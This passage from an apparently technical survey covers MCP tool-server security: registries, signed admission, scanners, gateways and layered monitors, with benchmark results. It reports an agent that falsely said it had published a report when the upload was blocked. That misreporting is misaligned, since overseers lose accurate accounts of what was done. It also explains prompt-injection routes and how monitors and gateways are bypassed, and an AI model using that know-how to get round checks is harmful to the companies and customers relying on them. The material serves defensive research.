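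The hash protects only the files it covers. A container image includes most of the components the server needs, but a Python or JavaScript package often downloads its components separately, so the company has to pin those components too. A server can also fetch new code after it starts. A sandbox with a short list of permitted hosts would make this harder.

Pinning also preserves bugs. If the approved version has a flaw that lets outsiders run commands, every laptop keeps that flaw until somebody reviews and releases the repaired version. A company that pins its servers but reviews updates only twice a year may be worse off than one that installs every update immediately.

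### A remote server behind a fixed address

With a remote server, the company has no package to pin, and fixing the address doesn't stop the operator from replacing the code behind it. The company can still save the tool names, descriptions and schemas it approved, and compare them with what the server sends at each connection. Microsoft says it blocks a call if a tool's description has drifted from the approved one. Such checks are a good defence against descriptions poisoned after approval. But the operator of a remote email server could start secretly keeping a copy of each message without changing the descriptions. Approving a remote server therefore depends largely on whether the company trusts the operator, and the company limits the damage mainly by limiting the data it sends.

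### What a public listing proves

The official MCP Registry requires publishers to prove that they control the name they publish under, with a GitHub account, a domain record or a file on a website. It leaves scanning servers' code to others. Its *moderation policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers.

It is worth checking that a publisher controls the name it uses in a registry. When Errico and colleagues wrote, Slack had no official MCP server, but a public package site offered two unofficial ones, `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`. A worker could easily mistake the second for an official upgrade. This check makes it harder for strangers to publish as Slack, but they can still publish a dangerous Slack server under their own name. Errico and colleagues worry that users will take a registry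 listing as a sign that someone has examined the code.

Many other registries are only lists of links. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found that 6.75% of the links to server files on the registry mcp.so were invalid, and that 10.11% of entries on MCP Store, another registry, had no introductory documentation. These problems are signs of neglect more than of danger. The paper also reports a GitHub token exposed on mcp.so, which is more worrying because anyone who copied such a token could add malicious tool descriptions to an honest developer's server.

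*MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of MCP defences, explains that once a malicious server has entered through the registry, later software may work as intended and still cause harm by running it. A private registry can take candidates from a public one, provided the company reviews each server itself.

### Attested admission

A host that connects to a server needs some way to know that the company approved it. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes that servers publish a signed statement at a fixed web path. Metere's company, Enclawed, sells the software. For the warehouse server, a shortened statement might be:

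```json
{"id": "warehouse.example", "publisher": "example-corp",
 "version": "2.3.1", "clearance": "restricted",
 "netAllowedHosts": ["warehouse.example"],
 "signerKeyId": "example-corp-2026", "signature": "..."}
```

The host already holds a list of public keys that the company trusts. Before the agent can call a tool, the host checks that

- one of those keys signed the statement and has not expired,
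- the company allows that key to vouch for the stated clearance,
- the signature matches the contents,
- the clearance is high enough for the work, and
- the server's address is on the signed list, if there is one.

Clearances have numerical ranks, and a server at level *s* may handle work that requires level *r* only if

rank(*s*) ≥ rank(*r*).

The default scheme ranks internal data 1, confidential data 2 and restricted data 3. The warehouse server could therefore receive confidential customer records, but a server with only internal clearance could not.

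Passing these checks admits the server, but the host still refuses any tool that the company has not separately listed as permitted. In Metere's main example, an agent using Google's Gmail server may search messages and create drafts, but if it tries to delete everything, the host refuses the request before it reaches the network.

The host refused all 12 invalid statements and all 31 disguised tool names in Metere's main tests. In a larger run, a language model generated 27,025 distinct tool names and 14,378 forged statements, and the host refused those too. The larger run adds little evidence, because the host accepts only exact tool names and the model had no trusted signing key. The smaller tests were more useful because they revealed a weakness in how an earlier version tied a statement to the server's address.

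The signature covers the server's version number, but not a hash of its code or its tool list. An operator can therefore change the code or the tool list and keep presenting the same valid statement. Metere acknowledges this and leaves detecting later changes to separate monitoring software. The design also cannot yet revoke a single statement before its signer's key expires. Public servers, including Google's, do not publish these statements, so Metere's Gmail connection skips the check and relies on a signed configuration file on the host's side.

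### How well scanners find flaws

A company with hundreds of candidate servers needs software to do much of the review. The best results so far are in *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scanner that looks for tool arguments that reach a dangerous operation without an adequate check.

One of the flaws they found was in bytebot, a popular agent for operating a computer. Its file-writing tool inserted the requested file path into a system command that ran with administrator rights. An attacker could write a path that ended that command and began another, and so gain full control of the container.

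VIPER-MCP first traces such routes through the source code. It then connects an agent to the server and has a language model write requests meant to trigger the flaw and revise them after each failure. It reports a flaw only when the attack has a visible effect. Confirming a flaw can take several attempts because agents often clean up strange arguments. In one case, the agent kept neutralising the hostile characters, and VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds.

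Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 260 servers, half of them with known flaws.

| Scanner | Harmless servers wrongly flagged, of 130 | Vulnerable servers missed, of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |

Cisco's scanner assessed servers largely by their tool descriptions, so it flagged powerful but legitimate tools and missed bugs that were visible only in the code.

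The 7.7% miss rate is misleadingly low. Of the 130 vulnerable servers, 67 were in the test only because VIPER-MCP had found their flaws in an earlier scan. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't look for, so all ten presumably came from the other 63 servers. That would be a miss rate of about 16% on those servers, still far lower than either competitor's rate on the full set.

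VIPER-MCP covers command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery (making the server contact an address the attacker chooses). It does not cover SQL injection, code injection, logic errors, authentication bypasses or information disclosure. It reads only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and it needs to run the server in isolation, which isn't always possible.

Sun and colleagues also assume that the server's author is careless rather than hostile. The altered Postmark server would probably pass the scan, because its author added the extra recipient deliberately and the attack didn't depend on an outsider supplying a strange argument. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a server's author is not hostile.

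A scan takes about 15 minutes on average, so a company could rescan 100 approved servers in roughly 26 hours on one machine. But the results depend heavily on the choice of language model. In a separate test with smaller models, the best combination confirmed flaws in 88 of the 130 vulnerable servers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to write and judge the attacks, the scanner confirmed flaws in two at most, because the model refused to write them. A company that didn't notice the refusals could wrongly conclude that its servers were safe.

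### An audit of 414 live servers

Source code doesn't show how an operator has configured a server, so *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers already running on the internet. Padilla, an independent researcher, confirmed 640 servers in four scans during July 2026 and ran a fuller set of tests on 414.

The audit produced 68 reportable vulnerabilities, which Padilla checked by hand. One server passed search terms straight into its database, so a crafted search returned far more than it should have. Another would fetch any web address, apparently including the internal one that supplies cloud credentials. Padilla inferred this from a rise in response time from 0.3 to 11.9 seconds, but didn't retrieve any credentials.

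Padilla also reports that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Some of these used fixed tokens or API keys instead, so they were not all open. The one scan that counted open servers found that 106 of 464 (22.8%) let anyone call their tools without a credential. The 91.8% is also high largely because Padilla left out servers that demanded authentication at the start. Zhou and colleagues included such servers in their larger survey and found that about 70% of the servers surveyed did not use OAuth.

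Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run system commands without requiring a login. Padilla identified them from their names, descriptions and parameters, so some may do less than their names suggest. The automated tests rely on similar clues, so the 68 checked vulnerabilities are firmer evidence than the counts for each type of flaw, although one person did all the manual checking.

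Servers can disappear quickly, which may be the most useful finding for a company that keeps a registry. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Many were probably experiments that no company would approve. But a registry that identifies a remote server only by its address can soon be out of date, and the same faulty code may reappear at an address that nobody has reviewed.

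### What a gateway does

A registry doesn't stop a worker from connecting to an unapproved server. Microsoft recommends placing every remote server behind a gateway that checks logins and permissions, limits call rates and keeps a log. A gateway can also run policy rules, hide tools a role may not use and hold credentials so they never reach workers' laptops.

If an approved email server turns out to be malicious, a gateway lets the security team cut it off for every agent at once. Without a gateway, the team has to find and change each installation, and it may not have a complete list of them.

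The gateway can act only on traffic that passes through it, so a worker who runs a local server on a laptop can bypass it. Microsoft wants to find these servers through monitoring software on laptops, code repositories and developers' editors, and then block them until someone has reviewed them. It describes doing this automatically as a goal.

### Running costs and outages

A gateway adds a step to every tool call. *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways and found that a call typically took about 0.6 seconds through four of them and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds through two others. Calls through the seventh, made by Enkrypt, took between 2.6 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-5.4, and became slower as the number of available tools grew. The paper reports no runs without a gateway, so its figures don't measure how much time a gateway adds.

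The operating burden is harder to measure and probably larger. Staff have to review updates, maintain lists of tools for each role, answer requests for new servers and be on call when the gateway fails. If approval takes three weeks, some workers will install the server without it.

A gateway is also a single point of failure. If the gateway and the warehouse server each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the agent loses access to the warehouse for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 without the gateway. When the gateway fails, the agent also loses email and every other tool behind it. A gateway that holds everyone's credentials is an obvious target, and a break-in can be serious, as shown by the flaw in Docker's MCP gateway that let a malicious container gain administrator rights on the host.

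The company has to decide in advance what happens if the gateway goes down. If the system fails closed, agents stop using their tools and customers wait. If it fails open, agents connect to the servers directly, without the gateway's rules or logs, so an attacker could remove those controls by crashing the gateway. Failing open is impossible for any server whose credentials only the gateway holds.

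When Metere's software can't verify a server, it similarly either refuses the connection (in strict mode) or records a warning and lets the host decide whether to continue (in open mode). For the support agent, a sensible compromise might be to fail open for public delivery information and closed for customer records and outgoing email. None of the gateway tests described here measured what happens during an outage.

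### Flat and hierarchical tool lists

Zheng and colleagues mainly studied how a gateway presents tools to the agent. A flat gateway puts every available tool into the model's context at the start. A hierarchical gateway gives the model a few tools for looking up others as it needs them.

They tested four flat gateways and three hierarchical ones. The benchmark has 524 tasks, but the main results come from 450 of them: 150 ordinary tasks, 150 in which the attacker writes to the agent directly, and 150 in which the attack arrives indirectly. Zheng and colleagues then added up to 1,500 tools that had nothing to do with the task. With GPT-5.4, the averages were:

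| | Flat, no extra tools | Flat, 1,500 extra | Hierarchical, no extra tools | Hierarchical, 1,500 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 87.2% | 83.3% | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| Text per turn, in tokens | 8,300 | 233,300 | 9,100 | 12,600 |
| Time per task | 20.8 s | 64.1 s | 30.1 s | 38.7 s |
| Success of attacks planted in tools | 53.9% | 45.1% | about 31% | about 31% |

The flat gateways slowed down because the model had to read the whole list at every turn. The differences in completed tasks are too small to mean much, since two percentage points is three tasks out of 150 and each figure comes from a single run. The difference in cost is much larger. A company with a few dozen tools can reasonably use a flat list, and one that gives each role only the tools it needs may never have a long list.

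Hierarchical gateways were more secure than flat ones only against attacks planted in tools. Fewer of these attacks succeeded because hierarchical gateways often kept a hostile tool's text out of the model's context. With GPT-5.4, they made almost no difference when the hostile text was in the data a tool returned, as in the hostile ticket. They didn't help against direct attacks either, which succeeded 44.7% of the time with hierarchical gateways and 44.2% with flat ones.

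Among the three hierarchical gateways, attacks planted in tools succeeded about 20% of the time with Bifrost, 33% with Strata and 41% with Enkrypt. Bifrost did best partly because it shortens tool descriptions to save tokens, which may remove the attack. An attacker who knew this could presumably put the hostile text at the start of the description.

With the older GPT-5.1, hierarchical gateways seemed even safer, reducing the success of indirect attacks from 60.5% to 19.6%, but the attacks failed because many agents couldn't follow the steps for finding a tool and called ones that didn't exist. For the same reason, the agents completed only 47.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.3% for flat gateways.

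These results may not hold for a company whose tools resemble one another. Zheng and colleagues removed any extra tool that was related to the task, so no agent had to choose between two similar email tools. They also ran the gateways in their default settings and did not test logins, roles, credential storage, policy rules, audit logs or outages. The benchmark therefore mostly measures the drawbacks of a long tool list and provides very little evidence about governance.

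### Policy engines in each service

Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the identity software company Gluu, objects to relying on a gateway at all. In a talk reported in Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, he argued that a check at the gateway implies that all traffic beyond it is trusted. That contradicts zero trust, the principle that a system should check every request wherever it comes from.

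In the support company, an intruder on the internal network might bypass the gateway and call the warehouse server directly. If the server accepts internal traffic without checking it, the call will succeed. Schwartz wants a policy engine inside each service, so that the warehouse server applies its own rules to every request and logs each decision. He also notes that access can depend on facts specific to the data, such as an agreement between two organisations, and that these may be more readily available to the service that holds the data.

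Microsoft argues for central control because a gateway gives administrators one perimeter to manage, where "Policies land once and apply everywhere." If a company bans sending customer data to a certain supplier, it changes one rule. With 40 policy engines it has to update all 40, and any it misses could still let the data through. Schwartz accepts that his approach would produce many more logs and that people would need better tools to use them.

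A company also can't put a policy engine inside a server that somebody else operates. For a remote email service, the company can enforce policy only on its own side of the connection, through a gateway or similar check.

Schwartz is right about internal services with sensitive data, and the company can address much of Microsoft's concern by writing the rules centrally and distributing them to each service. Liu's scripted tests suggest that splitting the rules between a gateway and the server doesn't have to weaken them, but the tests covered only one carefully built system. Neither Schwartz nor Microsoft reports how often rules become inconsistent across many services, or how often attackers get around a gateway.

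## How the controls are combined

Every control described so far has gaps, so nearly every proposal combines several, with each meant to block attacks that others miss. This works only if the controls fail on different attacks and combining them doesn't allow an attack that one of them would have blocked on its own.

### Thirteen threats and five controls

Errico and colleagues match their five controls to 13 threats in a table, where 41 of the 65 cells contain a measure such as version pinning. The version below replaces each measure with its effect. "Prevent" means the measure could stop or limit the harm, and "Record" means it only logs the harm or raises an alert.

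| Threat | Authentication | Provenance | Sandboxing | Policy | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in user content | – | Record | Prevent | Prevent | – |
| Data theft across systems | Prevent | Record | – | Prevent | Prevent |
| Lookalike servers | – | Record | – | – | Prevent |
| Post-approval change | – | Record | Prevent | Record | Prevent |
| Poisoned tool description | – | Record | – | Prevent | Prevent |
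| Instructions in a server's response | – | Record | Prevent | Prevent | – |
| Hostile code on the user's machine | – | – | Prevent | – | Prevent |
| Too many tools or permissions | Prevent | – | Prevent | – | Prevent |
| Weak or shared logins | Prevent | Record | – | – | Prevent |
| Tools that accept almost any request | – | Record | – | Prevent | Prevent |
| Exposed personal data | – | Record | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent |
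| Exposed passwords and keys | Prevent | Record | – | Prevent | Prevent |
| Abnormal agent behaviour | – | Record | – | Prevent | Record |
| **Filled cells** | **4** | **11** | **6** | **9** | **11** |

By this count, 28 entries could prevent harm and 13 only record it. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, the monitoring tools in the last row count as "Record", although Errico and colleagues also want such tools to suspend suspicious sessions automatically.

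All 11 provenance entries are for keeping records, though a system that enforces data labels, such as FIDES, would let some of them be used for prevention. The paper's four stated aims also emphasize records. Two of them are to make attempts to steal data detectable and to log what agents do, and a company could achieve both and still have its customer table stolen.

The first row, for the hostile ticket, has only two preventive entries: input and output filtering, listed under sandboxing, and injection pattern detection, listed under policy. Both have to recognise hostile text, so unfamiliar wording could get past both.

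The second row covers what happens if the agent obeys the ticket. Its preventive controls are role-based permissions, rate limits and lists of approved tools, none of which has to recognise an attack. They would make it much harder to steal the whole customer table. They would do little against the forwarded message that asks for one customer's address, because the agent may read that address, a single email doesn't exceed the rate limit, and the job requires both tools. No row includes a rule restricting who may receive an email, although such a rule would stop this theft.

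Counting filled cells can therefore mislead. The row on exposed personal data has four, but two of them could be the same scanner. At least seven of the 28 preventive entries scan text for instructions, personal data or secrets, and they are spread over five rows. If the company buys one scanner for all of them, a weakness in it affects all five rows. The row on hostile code on the user's machine has only two entries, a container and a ban on unapproved local servers, but they work in different ways and neither depends on recognising hostile code.

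The official server for Snowflake, a data warehouse, offers a tool called `execute_sql` that runs any query the agent writes. As a governance control, Errico and colleagues recommend replacing such tools with narrow ones whose queries the data team has reviewed, such as `get_revenue_for_month(month, year)`. If the support agent had only `get_order_status(order_id)`, it could not query the customer table, and nobody would need to write a pattern that tells good queries from bad ones.

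### Three places to put the checks

Errico and colleagues apply all five controls at one gateway, which lets the controls work together. Suppose the email server adds a tool for deleting messages. The gateway finds that the tool is not on the company's approved list and answers the agent's call with "tool unavailable". It also notifies the user and sends the tool's details to an administrator, who decides whether to approve it. The list is part of governance, the refusal is part of policy enforcement, and the record is part of provenance. The weakness is that any call that bypasses the gateway also bypasses all five controls.

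Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMCP*, build the checks into the protocol instead. Their design, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, starts with a registry that gives every user, agent, server, model and dataset a 32-character identity code and a digital credential. Two parties verify each other's credentials before they open a session. The session then gets a *security context*, a set of facts that travels with every call. For the support agent, a shortened context might be:

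```json
{"callChainId": "ticket-812",
 "delegatorChain": ["support-worker-17", "support-agent"],
 "riskLevel": "medium",
 "dataSensitivity": "sensitive",
 "toolId": "send_email"}
```

A call then takes four steps.

1. The agent fetches the tool's description, which states how sensitive the tool is and on whose behalf an agent may use it.
2. The agent attaches the security context to its request.
3. The service that runs the tool passes the context and the description to a policy engine.
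4. The engine permits the call, denies it, or permits it with conditions.

This lets the warehouse find out which worker a request came from, even if the support agent handed the task to a second agent that queried the warehouse. Every service also logs the same identifier for the whole chain of agents, so an investigator can join the logs.

However, the identity checks don't stop the attack in the hostile ticket, because the worker, the agent and the email tool are all genuine. Preventing the theft therefore depends on how the policy uses the risk level and the data's sensitivity. The context is created when the session opens, and a risk level set then can't reflect what the agent reads later. The sensitivity field could stop the theft if other software sets it from the data's origin, but the attacker can influence it if the misled agent fills it in.

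A tool's description can also forbid the agent to keep results in its long-term memory or use them to train a model. Once the tool's service has sent the data, though, it has to rely on the agent's host to comply. Running the registry would be a large job for the public internet, where anyone can publish a server, but a company could run one for its own systems.

The oldest arrangement puts the check in the host. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes the host as the point where MCP enforces policy, and human approval as the main and often the only defence against harmful agent actions. This is worrying because testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw.

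No existing layer can assess both what a message means and what a tool will do with it. A network firewall can inspect the message but can't interpret it, while a model's safety filter can assess the text but has no information about what the tool will do with it.

| Design | Where the check happens | What it has to trust | What happens to the hostile ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A proxy between agents and servers | That every call passes through it | Scanners may catch the text; tool lists and rate limits restrict the calls |
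| SMCP | The service that runs the tool, with a policy engine | The registry and the context attached to the call | The identities are valid, so the result depends on the risk and sensitivity rules |
| Host approval | The application on the user's side | The host's software and the user's attention | The worker sees the proposed email and may approve it |

A company could use all three, with approval prompts for rare and serious actions, a gateway for shared rules, and a further check inside the services that hold its most sensitive data. The usual argument for combining controls is that multiplying their individual failure rates gives a much lower overall rate.

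### The multiplication argument

Suppose fixed rules miss a share *p*₁ of dangerous actions, and a language model judge misses a share *p*₂. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only *p*₁ × *p*₂ of those actions. Two layers that each miss 10% would together miss 1%, and a third with the same miss rate and independent mistakes would reduce this to 0.1%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The rule layer consisted of 174 text patterns. The judges were chat models that read the proposed action and answered allow, warn, block or review. An answer of "review" refers the action to a person and counts as a catch in the results below.

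| Pair | Missed by each layer alone | Missed by both, if unrelated | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The share of actions that both the rules and the judge missed was almost exactly the product of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, the share was nearly five times the product, because they tended to miss the same actions.

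Yang converts these results into a number of effective layers:

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

P_joint is the share of actions that all the layers missed, and g is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. If two layers' mistakes are unrelated, n = 2. If two equally accurate layers miss exactly the same actions, n = 1, because the second layer catches nothing that the first missed.

For the rules and the judge, g = √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, so

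n = ln(7/560) / ln(0.119) ≈ 2.1.

For the two judges, g = 0.105, so

n = ln(29/560) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3.

The second judge therefore added about a third of a layer. The value for the rules and the judge is slightly above 2, but that is probably chance, because it is based on seven missed actions where multiplication predicts about eight. The 95% intervals are 1.72 to 2.48 for the rules and the judge, and 1.16 to 1.49 for the two judges.

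### Why judges miss the same actions

Some dangerous actions are harder to recognise than others, and this alone makes mistakes overlap. Suppose that half of all dangerous actions are easy, and each judge misses 1% of them, while the other half are hard, and each judge misses 20%. Each judge then misses 10.5% overall. Even if the two make unrelated mistakes within each half, together they miss

(0.01² + 0.20²) / 2 ≈ 2.0%,

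almost twice the 1.1% that multiplying the overall rates would give. In general, if *q* is the chance of missing a particular action, the share that both miss is the average of *q*², which equals the square of the average plus the variance of *q*. The more the actions vary in difficulty, the less a second similar layer adds. Software engineers have known this since the 1980s, when Eckhardt and Lee used the same reasoning to explain why programs written by separate teams fail on the same inputs.

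Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap comes from difficulty. The estimates ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on how the study measured difficulty and counted misses. Using judges from different companies didn't eliminate the overlap. When a DeepSeek model joined the OpenAI and Anthropic judges, each pair it formed with them was equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.43 layers, about the same as pairs from one company.

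A layer's accuracy on its own also poorly predicted what it added to a stack. An extra pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under a stricter count that treats referrals to a person as misses. The pack added nothing to any stack that already had three judges, because those judges already caught whatever the new rules caught. A company that wants to know whether an extra layer helps has to run the whole stack on the same actions and count what still gets through.

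The stricter count also changes how the judges compare. One judge, recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. All four judges together missed 5 actions if referrals count as catches and 19 if they don't. That second figure is higher than the 7 to 14 missed by the rules combined with any single judge. Which count is right depends on whether someone is available to answer the referrals and how carefully they do so.

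### What the 1.3% leaves out

Most of the 560 dangerous actions in the test came from collections used to develop the rule layer. Of these, 129 came from the collection that Yang describes as its tuning set, and 344 came from a collection for which a rule was added whenever a case exposed a gap. The rules missed about 6% of the actions in each collection. The remaining 87 actions came from areas the rules were not written for, such as cloud services, and the rules missed 46 of them, or 52.9%. A company whose agents work in areas the rules were not written for should expect a miss rate closer to 52.9% than to 6%.

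The layers' mistakes also looked less independent on test cases from another team. Every layer missed most of the 558 risky shell scripts in that set, and when rules were paired with a judge, the overlap in their mistakes was about halfway between complete overlap and what unrelated mistakes would produce. On the main data, the study detected no overlap between the rules' and judges' mistakes, but a formal test failed to establish that they were independent.

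More importantly, nobody was attacking the system. The dangerous actions were a fixed list written without reference to these defences, so 1.3% is a share of that list and only weak evidence of an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who finds an action that gets past both layers can use it every day, and one who learns the rules can avoid them and face only the judge. Multiplying failure rates works for random failures, such as broken machine parts, but much less well against someone looking for actions that both layers miss.

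The rule layer belongs to AgentTrust, a system that Yang also appears to have described in two earlier reports, so Yang may have an interest in the results. However, Yang withdrew seven conclusions that failed further checks, including the claim that the rules and the judges are independent, and published the individual verdicts.

A shared dependency can undo the arithmetic too. Suppose that the rules and the judge both run at a gateway, and that a share *b* of dangerous calls never passes through it, perhaps because a worker has installed a local server. The total share missed is

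b + (1 − b) × p₁ × p₂.

With the miss rates in the table, a *b* of only 2% raises the total from 1.4% to 3.4%. A third layer at the gateway could not bring it below 2%. At that point, finding the unapproved servers would reduce the total more than any further check.

Each added layer can also block harmless actions. The two judges in the table raised false alarms on 16 and 18 of 379 harmless actions. Together they would flag between 18 and 34, or 4.7% to 9.0%, depending on how many of their false alarms overlap. Combining two similar judges is therefore a poor choice, since the second catches few extra attacks and can still interrupt legitimate tasks.

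### A mediator that restores the work and the leak

Yang's layers all judged the same action independently. In a working system, layers also pass requests to one another, and one may carry out an action that another would have stopped. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, studied this problem in a coding agent. Some of the agent's tasks include uploading a status report to an approved service, but its sandbox has no network connection, so a program outside the sandbox, called a mediator, sends approved requests for it. The attacker plants an instruction in material the agent reads, telling it to include a secret in the upload.

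The tests compared five set-ups on a small set of tasks and then on a larger one, running each task twice. The monitor checks only a request's destination. The last set-up also searches the request's contents for lines copied from files the workspace marks as sensitive. "Harm" means that a secret leaked, a protected file changed, or the agent contacted a forbidden service.

| Set-up | Harm, small set | Harmless tasks completed, small set | Harm, larger set | Harmless tasks completed, larger set |
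|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Monitor only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Monitor, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a search for secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone had no security failures, partly because it made uploads impossible. In the larger set, it completed all 12 runs that didn't need network access and none of the 12 that did. Adding the mediator made every upload work again, but it also let data leak through the approved service again.

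In the larger set, with the monitor alone, four runs leaked a secret and two changed a protected file. Adding the sandbox and the mediator prevented the two file changes, because the sandbox checks the file a program actually opens, while the monitor checks only the path named in the call. The four leaks remained because the mediator's route goes around the sandbox.

The search for secrets helped, but it detected only text that matched a stored line and missed a leak in both runs of one task.

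These samples are small, and running a task twice doesn't produce two independent tests. The sandbox's 6 of 8 reflects one upload task that failed both times. Even if the runs were independent, 0 harmful runs out of 36 would be compatible with a true rate of 8%, and 0 out of 14 with a rate of 19%. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the agent ran on one small model, a version of Google's Gemma. Both researchers work at Suprep AI Labs, and their raw records are not public. The main result doesn't depend much on the exact rates, though, because a single leak shows that the route exists.

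A follow-up found the same pattern with two products, SafeAgents and OpenShell. SafeAgents checks calls with a scanner and a model judge, and OpenShell is a sandbox. The researchers used their own mediator and don't claim to have found a flaw in either product.

| Set-up | Harmful runs, of those with a valid result | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither product | 10 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
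| SafeAgents | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| OpenShell | 0 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, without a mediator | 0 of 9 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, with a mediator | 2 of 7 | 4 of 4 |

Twelve attack runs are missing from the table because the judge produced no usable answer. In a later replay of the same inputs, the judge appeared to use up its 256-token output limit. SafeAgents blocks a call when its judge fails, so the errors didn't let those calls through, but they make the rates for the SafeAgents set-ups unreliable.

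The two leaks through the mediator never reached the judge, because SafeAgents runs its judge only when the scanner finds something, and the scanner found nothing in these calls. A judge placed behind a scanner in this way can settle doubtful cases, but even a very good one can't catch what the scanner misses. The multiplication argument applies only if each layer examines every action.

### Approving the contents as well as the destination

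The monitor checked only the destination, so it approved the report with or without a secret in it. The mediator treated this permission to contact the service as permission to send the text. It thus became a confused deputy, using network access that the agent lacked to send text that nobody had approved.

The support agent's email rule has the same gap, so a registered customer could have other people's orders emailed to an approved address. The gap is in the rule, not in where the check happens, because the whole call passes through the monitor, which could read the body.

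Singh and Srinivasa tried approving the contents too, with a rule that allowed only a few exact versions of the status report. They tested it with one attack and one legitimate upload, running each twice.

| Rule for the contents | Attacks that leaked the secret | Honest uploads delivered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Exact text | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Exact text, with differences in formatting ignored | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

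The exact rule rejected the honest reports because the agent had written a line break in a different form. The last version of the rule allowed for such differences, and it accepted the honest reports while still blocking the secret. It was designed after the cause of the earlier failure was known and tested on only four runs, so the result shows that such a rule can work but not how often it would.

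Each of the four times the exact rule blocked an upload, the agent reported that it had published the report. A company relying on these reports would have counted four successful uploads and no blocked attacks. Singh and Srinivasa instead checked what had arrived at the receiving service. This method can also fail. In a separate set of 72 runs, their software missed three leaks that a later check found.

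A rule on contents was easy to write here because the report's contents were always the same. The support agent could do something similar for its most common task. Ordinary code could fill in a template, such as "Your order 4471 is out for delivery", with the order number and status from the warehouse, so that no text written by the model leaves the company. A complaint about a rude driver needs a free-form reply, which a person could read before it is sent.

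The template would work well alongside a token limited to one customer and a rule that allows email only to that customer's registered address. The token limits what the agent can read, the template limits what it can say, and the address rule limits whom it can tell. The token and the address rule both depend on the account record. If a thief changes a customer's registered address, the rule will allow email to the thief's address. The other two controls would still limit what the thief learns to the status of that customer's orders.

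## How far the controls' efficacy has been measured

If the support company adopts the rule that allows email only to a customer's registered address, asking whether the rule works could mean asking whether every agent has it, whether it behaves as its author intended, or whether fewer customers lose their data because of it.

An administrator can check each agent's settings to see whether a rule against emailing strangers is turned on. Finding out whether the rule blocks those emails takes test calls, such as an email to a stranger, an email that hides the stranger in the blind-copy field, and an email sent through a tool that bypasses the monitor enforcing the rule. Measuring whether the rule prevents theft requires exposing agents with and without it to the same attacks and counting the thefts.

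How widely a control is deployed, whether it is implemented correctly and whether it prevents attacks are separate questions, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others. Zhou and colleagues found OAuth on about 30% of live MCP servers, but all 119 that they tested had at least one flaw. A hash-chained log can run on every machine without bugs and still not prevent theft.

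Suppose the rule stops 90% of thefts in a laboratory, 80% of the company's agents have it, and it works correctly on 70% of those. If attackers pick agents at random, the share of thefts the company prevents is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%.

Attackers who can tell which agents lack the rule will do better than that.

Errico and colleagues give no detailed benchmarks for the overhead of enforcing their controls, and they treat "no user-perceptible latency increase" as a design objective. Figures on harm have to come from people who built particular defences and attacked them, and who have measured harm in very different ways.

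### Figures from seven MCP defences

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş took results for six MCP defences from the papers describing them and listed these beside the results for their own scanner, CASCADE. Siameh, Addobea and Liu tested three hardening settings: a prompt shield, role-based permissions and rate limits. MCPShield has a language model assess a server at three stages of a tool call. MCP Guardian combines logins, rate limits, text patterns and logging. MCP-Guard, a separate system, uses patterns, a trained classifier and, for doubtful cases, a language model. MINDGUARD examines the model's attention patterns.

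*Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) presents the sixth defence, which verifies that nobody has altered a tool's description, has a second model vet the description before the agent reads it, and applies simple checks while the agent runs.

| Defence | Tested on | Reported benefit | Harmless activity blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hardening settings | 15 servers | Successful exploits cut by 37.2%, 47.5% and 51.3% on average | Not reported |
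| MCPShield | 76 malicious servers, six models | Protection rate raised from 10.05% to 95.30% | 2.35% to 29.41%, depending on the model |
| MCP Guardian | One server | Scenario tests only | Not reported |
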